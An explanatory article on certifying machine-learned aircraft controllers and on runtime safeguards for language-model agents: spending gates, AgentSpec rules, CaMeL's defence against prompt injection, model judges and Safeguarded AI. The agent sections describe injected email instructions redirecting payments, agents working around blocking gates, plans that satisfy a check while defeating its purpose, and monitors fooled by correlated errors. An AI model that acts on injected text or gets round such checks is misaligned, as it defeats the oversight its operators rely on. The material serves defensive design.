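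The engineering body SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which would give developers an agreed way to show compliance. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, with a new target of 31 December.

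The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours starting with narrow, less critical uses. It acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that traditional design assurance isn't enough for such systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report published in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI for uses such as autonomous flight control.

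| Rules | Status | Learning methods | Human role | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | Supervised and unsupervised | AI Levels 1 and 2 | EASA's initial policy excludes A and B |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft | Supervised only, with no learning in service | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft | C or below |
| FAA | Case by case | Networks that stay fixed in service come first | First trial only advises the pilot | Starts low, for example at D |

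Under these limits, the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 would not cover the racing drones' policies, however well they have flown, because they were trained by reinforcement learning. It would also exclude a network that alone controlled an airliner's control surfaces, because that software would have to meet Level A. The ACAS Xu networks do meet the limit on training method, because engineers used supervised learning to train them to copy a table.

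Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into learning assurance because it has no labelled answers to check. The policy generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so engineers have no fixed data set to inspect for gaps. A reward also replaces the requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of their standard, and EUROCAE's analysis of what the standard would need is due in June 2027.

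A developer could train a policy by reinforcement learning and then use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The copy might formally qualify, but learning assurance would mainly show that it matched the original. Someone would still have to show that the original was safe.

### Why the network has to stop learning

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can stay fixed once it is in the aircraft. The FAA calls such a system "learned" and distinguishes it from a "learning" system, which keeps changing in service. All the test results described above apply to one set of weights, so a system that updates its weights in flight will soon be running on weights that nobody has tested.

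Aircraft used self-adjusting controllers long before neural networks were common. The X-15 rocket plane climbed almost out of the atmosphere, where its control surfaces had little effect, then returned to dense air, where small movements of those surfaces had large effects. No single gain suited both conditions, so the third X-15 carried an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, which raised its own gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it.

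On 15 November 1967, during the climb on this X-15's 65th flight, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment upset the aircraft's systems. Near the peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the nose drifted off course. The pilot, Michael Adams, made the error worse, probably because he mistook an instrument's roll reading for sideslip. The aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin in an upside-down dive at roughly 120,000 feet, high enough that he might still have recovered.

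The controller then drove the aircraft into a violent pitching oscillation. It moved the tail surfaces as fast as they could go and did not lower its gain, though doing so could have stopped the oscillation. The forces tore the aircraft apart, and Adams died. The original loss of control came from the electrical trouble, the confusing display and the pilot's response to them, not from the adaptive controller, but the controller probably removed the last chance of recovery.

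The MH-96 had no proof of stability. Around 1980 control theorists found proofs for a broad class of adaptive controllers, and in 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed how easily a small modelling error could void them. In their best-known example, the controller assumes that the plant is a simple lag, 2/(s + 1). Negative feedback of any positive gain k keeps that plant stable, so raising k looks harmless. The true plant also has a fast, well-damped response that the model leaves out:

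2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

With this extra term, the loop becomes unstable once k exceeds about 17.

A simplified adaptive rule is enough to show the danger. Let the controller hold the output y at zero, and raise k whenever the measured y differs from zero:

dk/dt = y²

A square is never negative, so k can never decrease, and sensor noise alone keeps increasing it. A rapid oscillation of size 0.1 in the measurement has an average square of 0.005. Starting from zero, k then grows by 0.005 a second and passes 17 after about 57 minutes. A half-hour test would reveal no problem. Rohrs and colleagues used a more elaborate rule, but their gains drifted into instability in much the same way.

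Known remedies include capping k at 10 and stopping adaptation when the error is no larger than the noise. These work if the designer knows roughly what the model has left out. In a 2010 simulation of the X-15 flight by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, an adaptive controller derived from a Lyapunov proof kept the aircraft stable. But a network that learned in flight could have thousands of drifting parameters, and nobody knows how to set a safe cap for each.

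The common alternative is gain scheduling, in which engineers calculate and store the gains for each flight condition in advance, so they can check each one. Similarly, developers of neural networks can collect data in service, retrain the network on the ground and submit the new version for approval.

The FAA has not banned adaptive control. Its *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) tells applicants who want adaptive autopilots to coordinate with the agency, which is drafting policy for them. The list calls these systems "non-deterministic", which is a little misleading. Rohrs's controller would give the same commands every time if it started from the same gains and received the same measurements. But after an hour, it may respond to a given measurement differently than it did in the regulator's test.

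### Too strict, and not strict enough

One complaint about these rules is that they exclude the systems that could save the most lives. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve. A network that guided helicopters down through fog might prevent crashes, but a wrong instruction near the ground could cause one, so the software would probably be classed as Level A or B. EASA itself accepts that some uses of AI improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't.

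If such a network prevented ten crashes for each one it caused, keeping it out would lead to more deaths, but regulators need evidence for that ratio. They are starting with less critical functions to build up experience. They will learn from this whether the development process works, though a million hours of good altitude advice won't show that another network can recognise a landing site in snow.

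An industry speaker named Ford, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, would judge each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". This is reasonable where engineers can establish the behaviour, but they have trouble doing so for neural networks. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers systems unsuitable for safety-related uses if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision.

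A conventional monitor of the kind ASTM F3269 describes could allow a network to do more. It would work well for a limit such as minimum altitude. For landing in fog, the monitor would have to detect a bad landing site, and if a conventional program could do that reliably, there would be less need for the network.

The opposite complaint is that learning assurance provides evidence only about the development process. A company can define the domain, check its data, record every training run and still install a network with a dangerous fault. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone is insufficient because no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a large range of inputs.

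DO-178C also relies largely on evidence about a process, and airliners that depend on it have an excellent record. Defenders can cite that record, but it is weak support for a process whose final product nobody can read, because it comes from programs that people wrote and reviewed. DO-178C has had failures, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The flight-control software broadly did what its requirements specified, but those requirements let it push the nose down based on readings from a single faulty sensor. Investigators could still read the software's logic, find the mistake and correct it.

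Formal verification could close part of this gap, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the methods that EASA is exploring. The altitude network has few inputs, so a verifier might well prove that it never recommends a level above the aircraft's ceiling. But a proof needs a precisely stated property. Nobody has a formula for which camera images show a runway, so the evidence for that requirement will still have to come from samples.

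## Language-model agents: which guarantees carry over

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that send an email, run code or make a payment. The result of each action goes back to the model, which chooses the next one, so the agent and its surroundings form a closed loop. The plant is now a company's software and the people who deal with it. No equations of motion describe that plant, so the ordinary programs that agents replace had no stability proof either. When an agent replaces such a program, the company mainly loses traceability, because an auditor can no longer follow each decision back to a written policy. Runtime assurance can still give some firm guarantees, but only for rules that someone can state precisely.

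### A budget the agent cannot exceed

Suppose an online shop gives an agent two tools, one that pays refunds and one that edits customer records. The shop wants to pay out no more than £1,000 in refunds a day. Write s for today's total so far and r for the refund the agent requests. A gate, which is a small conventional program between the agent and the bank, allows the payment only if r is positive and

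s + r ≤ 1,000

and then adds r to s. The total starts at zero, and every payment the gate allows leaves it at £1,000 or less, so the states with s ≤ 1,000 form an invariant set. As with the water tank's shield, this holds whatever the policy does, even if a customer has tricked the model, and nobody needs to examine the model to prove it.

The proof depends on the gate's bookkeeping. If two requests for £80 arrive together when the total is £900, and the gate checks both before recording either, it will approve both and the total will reach £1,060. The gate must therefore handle one request at a time and set the money aside before paying. If the bank doesn't confirm a payment, the gate should count the money as spent unless it's confirmed that the payment failed. Programmers have long known how to do this, and the gate is small enough that formal verification is realistic.

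The tool for editing records is a bigger problem. If the shop automatically pays out customers' credit balances each month, an agent that can edit a balance can issue a refund without using the refund tool, and the gate's total would not include it. The shop has to count such edits as refunds or stop the agent from editing balances.

### Who deserves a refund

The budget limits the loss, but the agent could still pay the whole £1,000 to people who bought nothing, so the shop also wants to refund only those who deserve it. This rule also describes a set of states, those in which every refund went to someone who deserved it. But no program can determine whether the shop is in that set, so no gate can keep it there.

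| What runtime assurance needs | "Stay within the budget" | "Refund only those who deserve it" |
|---|---|---|
| A state it can measure | The ledger holds the total | No database records whether a vase arrived broken |
| A model of consequences | A £20 refund adds £20 to the total | Paying a false claim may encourage others |
| A written specification | One inequality | A policy with exceptions and judgement calls |
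| A backup action | Refuse the payment | Refusal is wrong if the customer is honest |
| Time to intervene | The check takes almost no time | An investigation may take days |

The shop can write a checkable substitute. For example, the gate could require that the order exists, arrived within the last 30 days and has not been refunded, and that the refund is no more than the price. These checks would still approve a customer who lies about a broken vase and reject an honest customer who complains on day 31. The gap between the substitute and the real aim also tends to grow, because dishonest customers learn what the gate checks.

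Refusing a payment is a safe backup for the budget because it leaves total spending unchanged, much as a robot arm on a fixed base can always stop moving. Other agents, like the walking robot, cannot always stop safely. If an agent responding to a break-in on a company's network does nothing, the intruder stays inside. Stopping halfway can also do harm, such as when an agent has removed a customer's old delivery address but not yet entered the new one.

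A language-model agent can usually wait for a safety check more easily than a jet, which keeps moving while its monitor calculates. A payment can be held for a few seconds, or until a person has reviewed it. Human review works only while people can keep up with the requests, as Waymo found when its cars sent requests for help to remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

### Fixed rules for tool calls

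*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) implements a general version of such a gate, in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a bank transfer, and the check is whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, the response is to pause and ask the user to confirm, so the user can stop the transfer if the agent has picked the wrong Bob.

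A rule can also stop the agent, run a prescribed action, or tell the language model to re-examine its plan. Re-examination gives a much weaker guarantee than the other responses, because it returns the decision to the model that proposed the action. A check can use the history of the current run, so it could add up the refunds in that run. A daily budget shared by several agents would still need a ledger kept outside the individual runs.

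The researchers tested the rules on an agent that controls a household robot, using a benchmark of dangerous instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, but with them it carried out none in any of the ten hazard categories. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

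Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks, so the zero shows that the rule language can express those hazards, but not that a designer would think of all the hazards in a real kitchen. One rule, which alone prevents 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios, allows the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. This rule works only if the agent identifies the object correctly.

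They also gave 750 risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the risk. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs. Most of the remaining misses were in one category, programs that leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long they take to run, which is hard to spot from a program's text.

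Writing rules takes work, so the researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them. For the household robot, its rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering plants. Another, for the coding agent, protected only the sensitive files that had appeared in its examples. A person therefore has to review the rules even if a model drafts them. Checking the rules took only 1 to 3 milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

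### Separating the plan from the data

An agent that reads customers' emails is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in an email, such as an order to pay a different account, as if they came from the shop. Training the model to resist such instructions helps but gives no guarantee. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what the injected text can affect.

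*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts facts from the untrusted data but has no tools. A conventional software interpreter runs the plan. It labels every value with its source and its permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

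In the shop, the plan might be to read each email, extract the order number, look up the order and refund the account on file. If an email contains an instruction to pay a different account, the quarantined model may be fooled, but the plan has no step that uses an account number from an email. At worst the model returns a wrong order number. If a badly written plan did take the account number from the email, the policy could block the payment because of where the number came from.

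Injected text therefore cannot add a step to the plan, whatever the quarantined model does. But it can influence a choice that the plan already contains. If the shop's plan is to refund anyone whose email reports damage, a customer who falsely reports damage will get a refund, because CaMeL does not check whether the report is true.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues found worse task completion when they ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks as intended, blocked 26, and in the other 22 allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. They did not run the tasks without CaMeL for comparison, so the model might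 have failed some of them anyway.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that fewer tasks will fail as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should produce fewer bad plans, and they may find permitted solutions to some of the blocked tasks. Other blocked tasks may have no permitted solution. For example, an agent normally has to take the account number from an invoice to pay it, and a policy against untrusted account numbers will block that however good the plan is.

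### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it may find a problem only after the agent has done most of the work. CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before it runs. It translates the plan into a finite-state machine, and a model checker tests every possible path against rules written in temporal logic. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. Of the 28 CaMeL policies for tools that change something, 22 could move entirely to this earlier stage. Others depend on facts that are known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file.

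The earlier check also allows rules about what must eventually happen. An example from a security team is

AG(ticket opened ⇒ AF(ticket resolved or escalated))

where AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". So whenever the agent opens a ticket, it must later resolve it or pass it on. The water tank's shield could not accept a rule like this, but the model checker can, because it has the whole plan in front of it.

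In a test with seven deliberately faulty plans for a security agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues designed the faults to fall outside CaMeL's scope, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but does not measure how often real plans go wrong.

One rule in this test also shows how easily a formal rule can miss its purpose. The rule is meant to ensure that a person approves before the agent disconnects a computer, but the formula requires only that the agent has called the tool that requests approval. Unless that tool waits for approval, the model checker would correctly report that a plan that ignores the answer satisfies the formula, and the agent could disconnect the computer without anyone's consent.

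The model of the plan is also too coarse to check the refund budget, because it cannot add up payments. It tracks yes-or-no facts, such as whether a tool has run, and allows a loop to repeat any number of times. The shop would therefore still need its gate.

### When another model is the judge

Fixed rules can't settle whether a claim is honest, so some systems ask a second model. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, combine a model's judgement with formal rules. A language model first extracts the rules from policy documents. Before each action, the guard selects the relevant rules, and models and other tools determine whether each condition in them is true. The guard then compares acting with not acting. Each option gets a score of e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies, and these scores are converted into probabilities. The guard allows the action if

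P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the user sets.

Suppose issuing a refund would break a 30-day limit with a weight of 2, while refusing it would break a rule on damaged goods with a weight of 3. Issuing the refund scores e³, or about 20, and refusing it scores e², or about 7.4. These scores give probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, so with ε at zero the guard allows the refund, even though it breaks the time limit.

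Chen and colleagues use finite weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing all of them absolutely would cause many false alarms. Finite weights are reasonable for deciding who deserves a refund, where rules conflict and have exceptions, but they would be a mistake for the budget because other rules could outweigh it.

The guard was tested on about 3,000 recorded runs in six web environments, including some in which an attacker had manipulated the agent. It identified 90.1 per cent of the broken rules and raised false alarms in 4.8 per cent of safe cases. It took more than 30 seconds per run, compared with milliseconds for AgentSpec's checks.

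When the guard supervised a working agent, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policies rose from 45 to 64 per cent, averaged over the six environments. On GitLab, a site for software developers, it rose from 23 to 51 per cent, so about half the completed tasks still broke a rule. These figures exclude tasks the agent failed to complete, so they don't measure how much useful work the guard prevented.

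Error rates like these matter more when most people are honest. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of undeserved refund claims and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of deserved ones. If 200 of 10,000 claims are undeserved, the judge approves 20 of them and rejects 180, but it also rejects 490 deserved claims, which make up nearly three-quarters of its rejections. Dishonest customers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, someone who submits ten versions of a false claim has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

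A panel of model judges can do better than one. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) describe a system they developed for agents that manage cloud computers. In one of their examples, an agent that needs disk space deletes a folder named "active" because it takes the name to mean backups still in progress. The folder holds the only usable backups. Ordinary access rules don't stop the deletion because the command is valid and the agent has permission. In their system, several models with different roles examine each proposed change and the evidence for it, then vote. Riskier changes need stronger agreement, and some roles have a veto.

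In their tests, a single judge approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The typical added delay was 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk. However, the safety figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, which are most like a disputed refund.

The benefit of a panel of judges depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each approve 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes, and a change needs all three votes. The panel approves 0.6 per cent of unsafe changes if the judges' errors are independent, but 18.5 per cent if they always make the same errors. He and Yu warn that models with similar training data or prompts tend to fail together, and that malicious text in the evidence could mislead the judges as well as the agent. They therefore require a mix of models and estimate how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

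Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, go further and argue that language models should not make consequential safety decisions, because a second model often shares the first one's blind spots. In their company's system, learned models propose actions in fields such as aircraft simulation and satellite tracking. A conventional rules engine can veto any action that breaks a hard limit, and validated physics software makes the final decision. This design is strong where trusted software can calculate the right answer. The shop has such software for its budget but not for judging claims about broken vases. It could still use a model to judge those claims behind the fixed gate, which would limit the cost of the model's mistakes to £1,000 a day.

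### A controller that can look for another way

The overrides in jets, tanks and cars all rely on the learned policy not bypassing its monitor. A flight controller clearly meets this condition, because its network can move the aircraft only by outputting numbers, and a switch determines whether those numbers reach the control surfaces.

An agent with general-purpose tools can plan, and it can often reach the same goal in several ways. If a gate blocks one action, the agent may treat the block like any other error and try something else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that the company's models had in some cases worked around restrictions instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact.

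The proof about the refund budget is still correct, but it assumes that every payment goes through the gate. In a flight controller, the wiring guarantees that every command passes through the equivalent check. With an agent, someone has to show that no combination of its tools can move money another way, and each new tool makes this harder. The agent must also be unable to change the gate's program, rules or ledger.

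It therefore helps to enforce the limit as close as possible to what it protects. The shop could pay refunds from a separate bank account that starts each day with only £1,000 and has no overdraft. The agent would then be unable to exceed the budget even if it got around the gate, provided it had no access to the shop's other accounts.

Ordinary testing is also weaker evidence for an agent than for a flight controller. Random inputs will seldom find a rare gap in a gate, but an agent that keeps trying to complete its task might. CaMeLoT and ShieldAgent can make this more likely because they explain why they reject an action. The explanations help the agent find an acceptable plan, which is useful if the rule captures what the designer wanted. If it doesn't, as with the rule about requesting approval, the agent may find a plan that passes the check but defeats the rule's purpose.

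### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal of proving that an AI system's actions will have acceptable effects on the world. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The pendulum's stability proof already has this form, with the equation of motion as its world model and the return to upright as its specification.

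The specification can allow for chance. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme based on these ideas, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The comparison matters because some harm would happen anyway. A hospital's scheduling system, for example, should not need a proof that no patient will ever die.

One objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model for systems that deal with people. The pendulum's model needs two state variables, but the refund agent's would have to include customers' honesty and their responses to the shop's rules. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) support Simplex-style protection around large models but list the accuracy of such abstractions as an unsolved problem. They note that the link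 between what sensors observe and the symbols in a formal model is often incomplete in open environments.

Supporters can reply that the model need not be exact. It can include ranges of possibilities as well as probabilities, and Ammann wants the programme's modelling language to handle both. A monitor can also compare the model with what happens and raise an alarm when they differ. Engineers use the same remedies for uncertain plants, with the same drawback that allowing for a wide range can make the system overly cautious. Suppose the shop will tolerate false claims in 5 per cent of its refunds, but knows only that between 1 and 20 per cent of claims are false. If the agent cannot tell which claims are false, a proof that covers the whole range would require it to refuse every refund.

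The other main objection is that nobody can specify harm. A specification that leaves out a type of harm permits it, and people disagree about which risks are acceptable. Zheng and colleagues also list writing specifications as an open problem. Ammann accepts that specifying harm is partly a social question, and the programme includes work on how to gather and combine the views of the people affected.

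A specification can be useful without defining everything that is good or bad. The refund budget prevents one kind of loss without defining who deserves a refund. A specification for a power grid could require voltages to stay within limits without settling what the electricity is for. The proposal is therefore much more plausible for narrow systems with known dangers than for a general assistant that can send any message to anyone.

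Proofs have also taken a lot of effort to produce, but that objection is weakening. Ammann's plan is for AI agents to search for proofs while a small, trusted program checks them, so nobody has to trust the agents. But if proofs become easy to produce, the main danger becomes mistakes in the world model and specification, which even a perfect proof does not reveal. The thesis therefore also calls for tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases.

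### Where Safeguarded AI stands

ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has run the £59 million programme since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. Ammann says its leaders hoped this would help build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's actions before they take effect.

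That plan changed in November 2025, when the programme cancelled its machine-learning track, which was meant to develop specialised AI for the work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the track went to software tools for modelling and proof.

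The programme then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, although the first-round projects continue. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says its main applications will now be in cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical software, and others to attack it. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

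ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress rather than to the objections about world models and harm. Even so, those objections apply much less to the new focus, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the computer it runs on, which makes it far easier to model than a customer or a supply chain. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

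Verified software would make the refund gate harder to break but would not help the shop decide who deserves a refund. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, including systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup. The programme is due to end in late 2027. She now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, which matters because a gatekeeper can restrain only systems whose operators choose or are required to use one.
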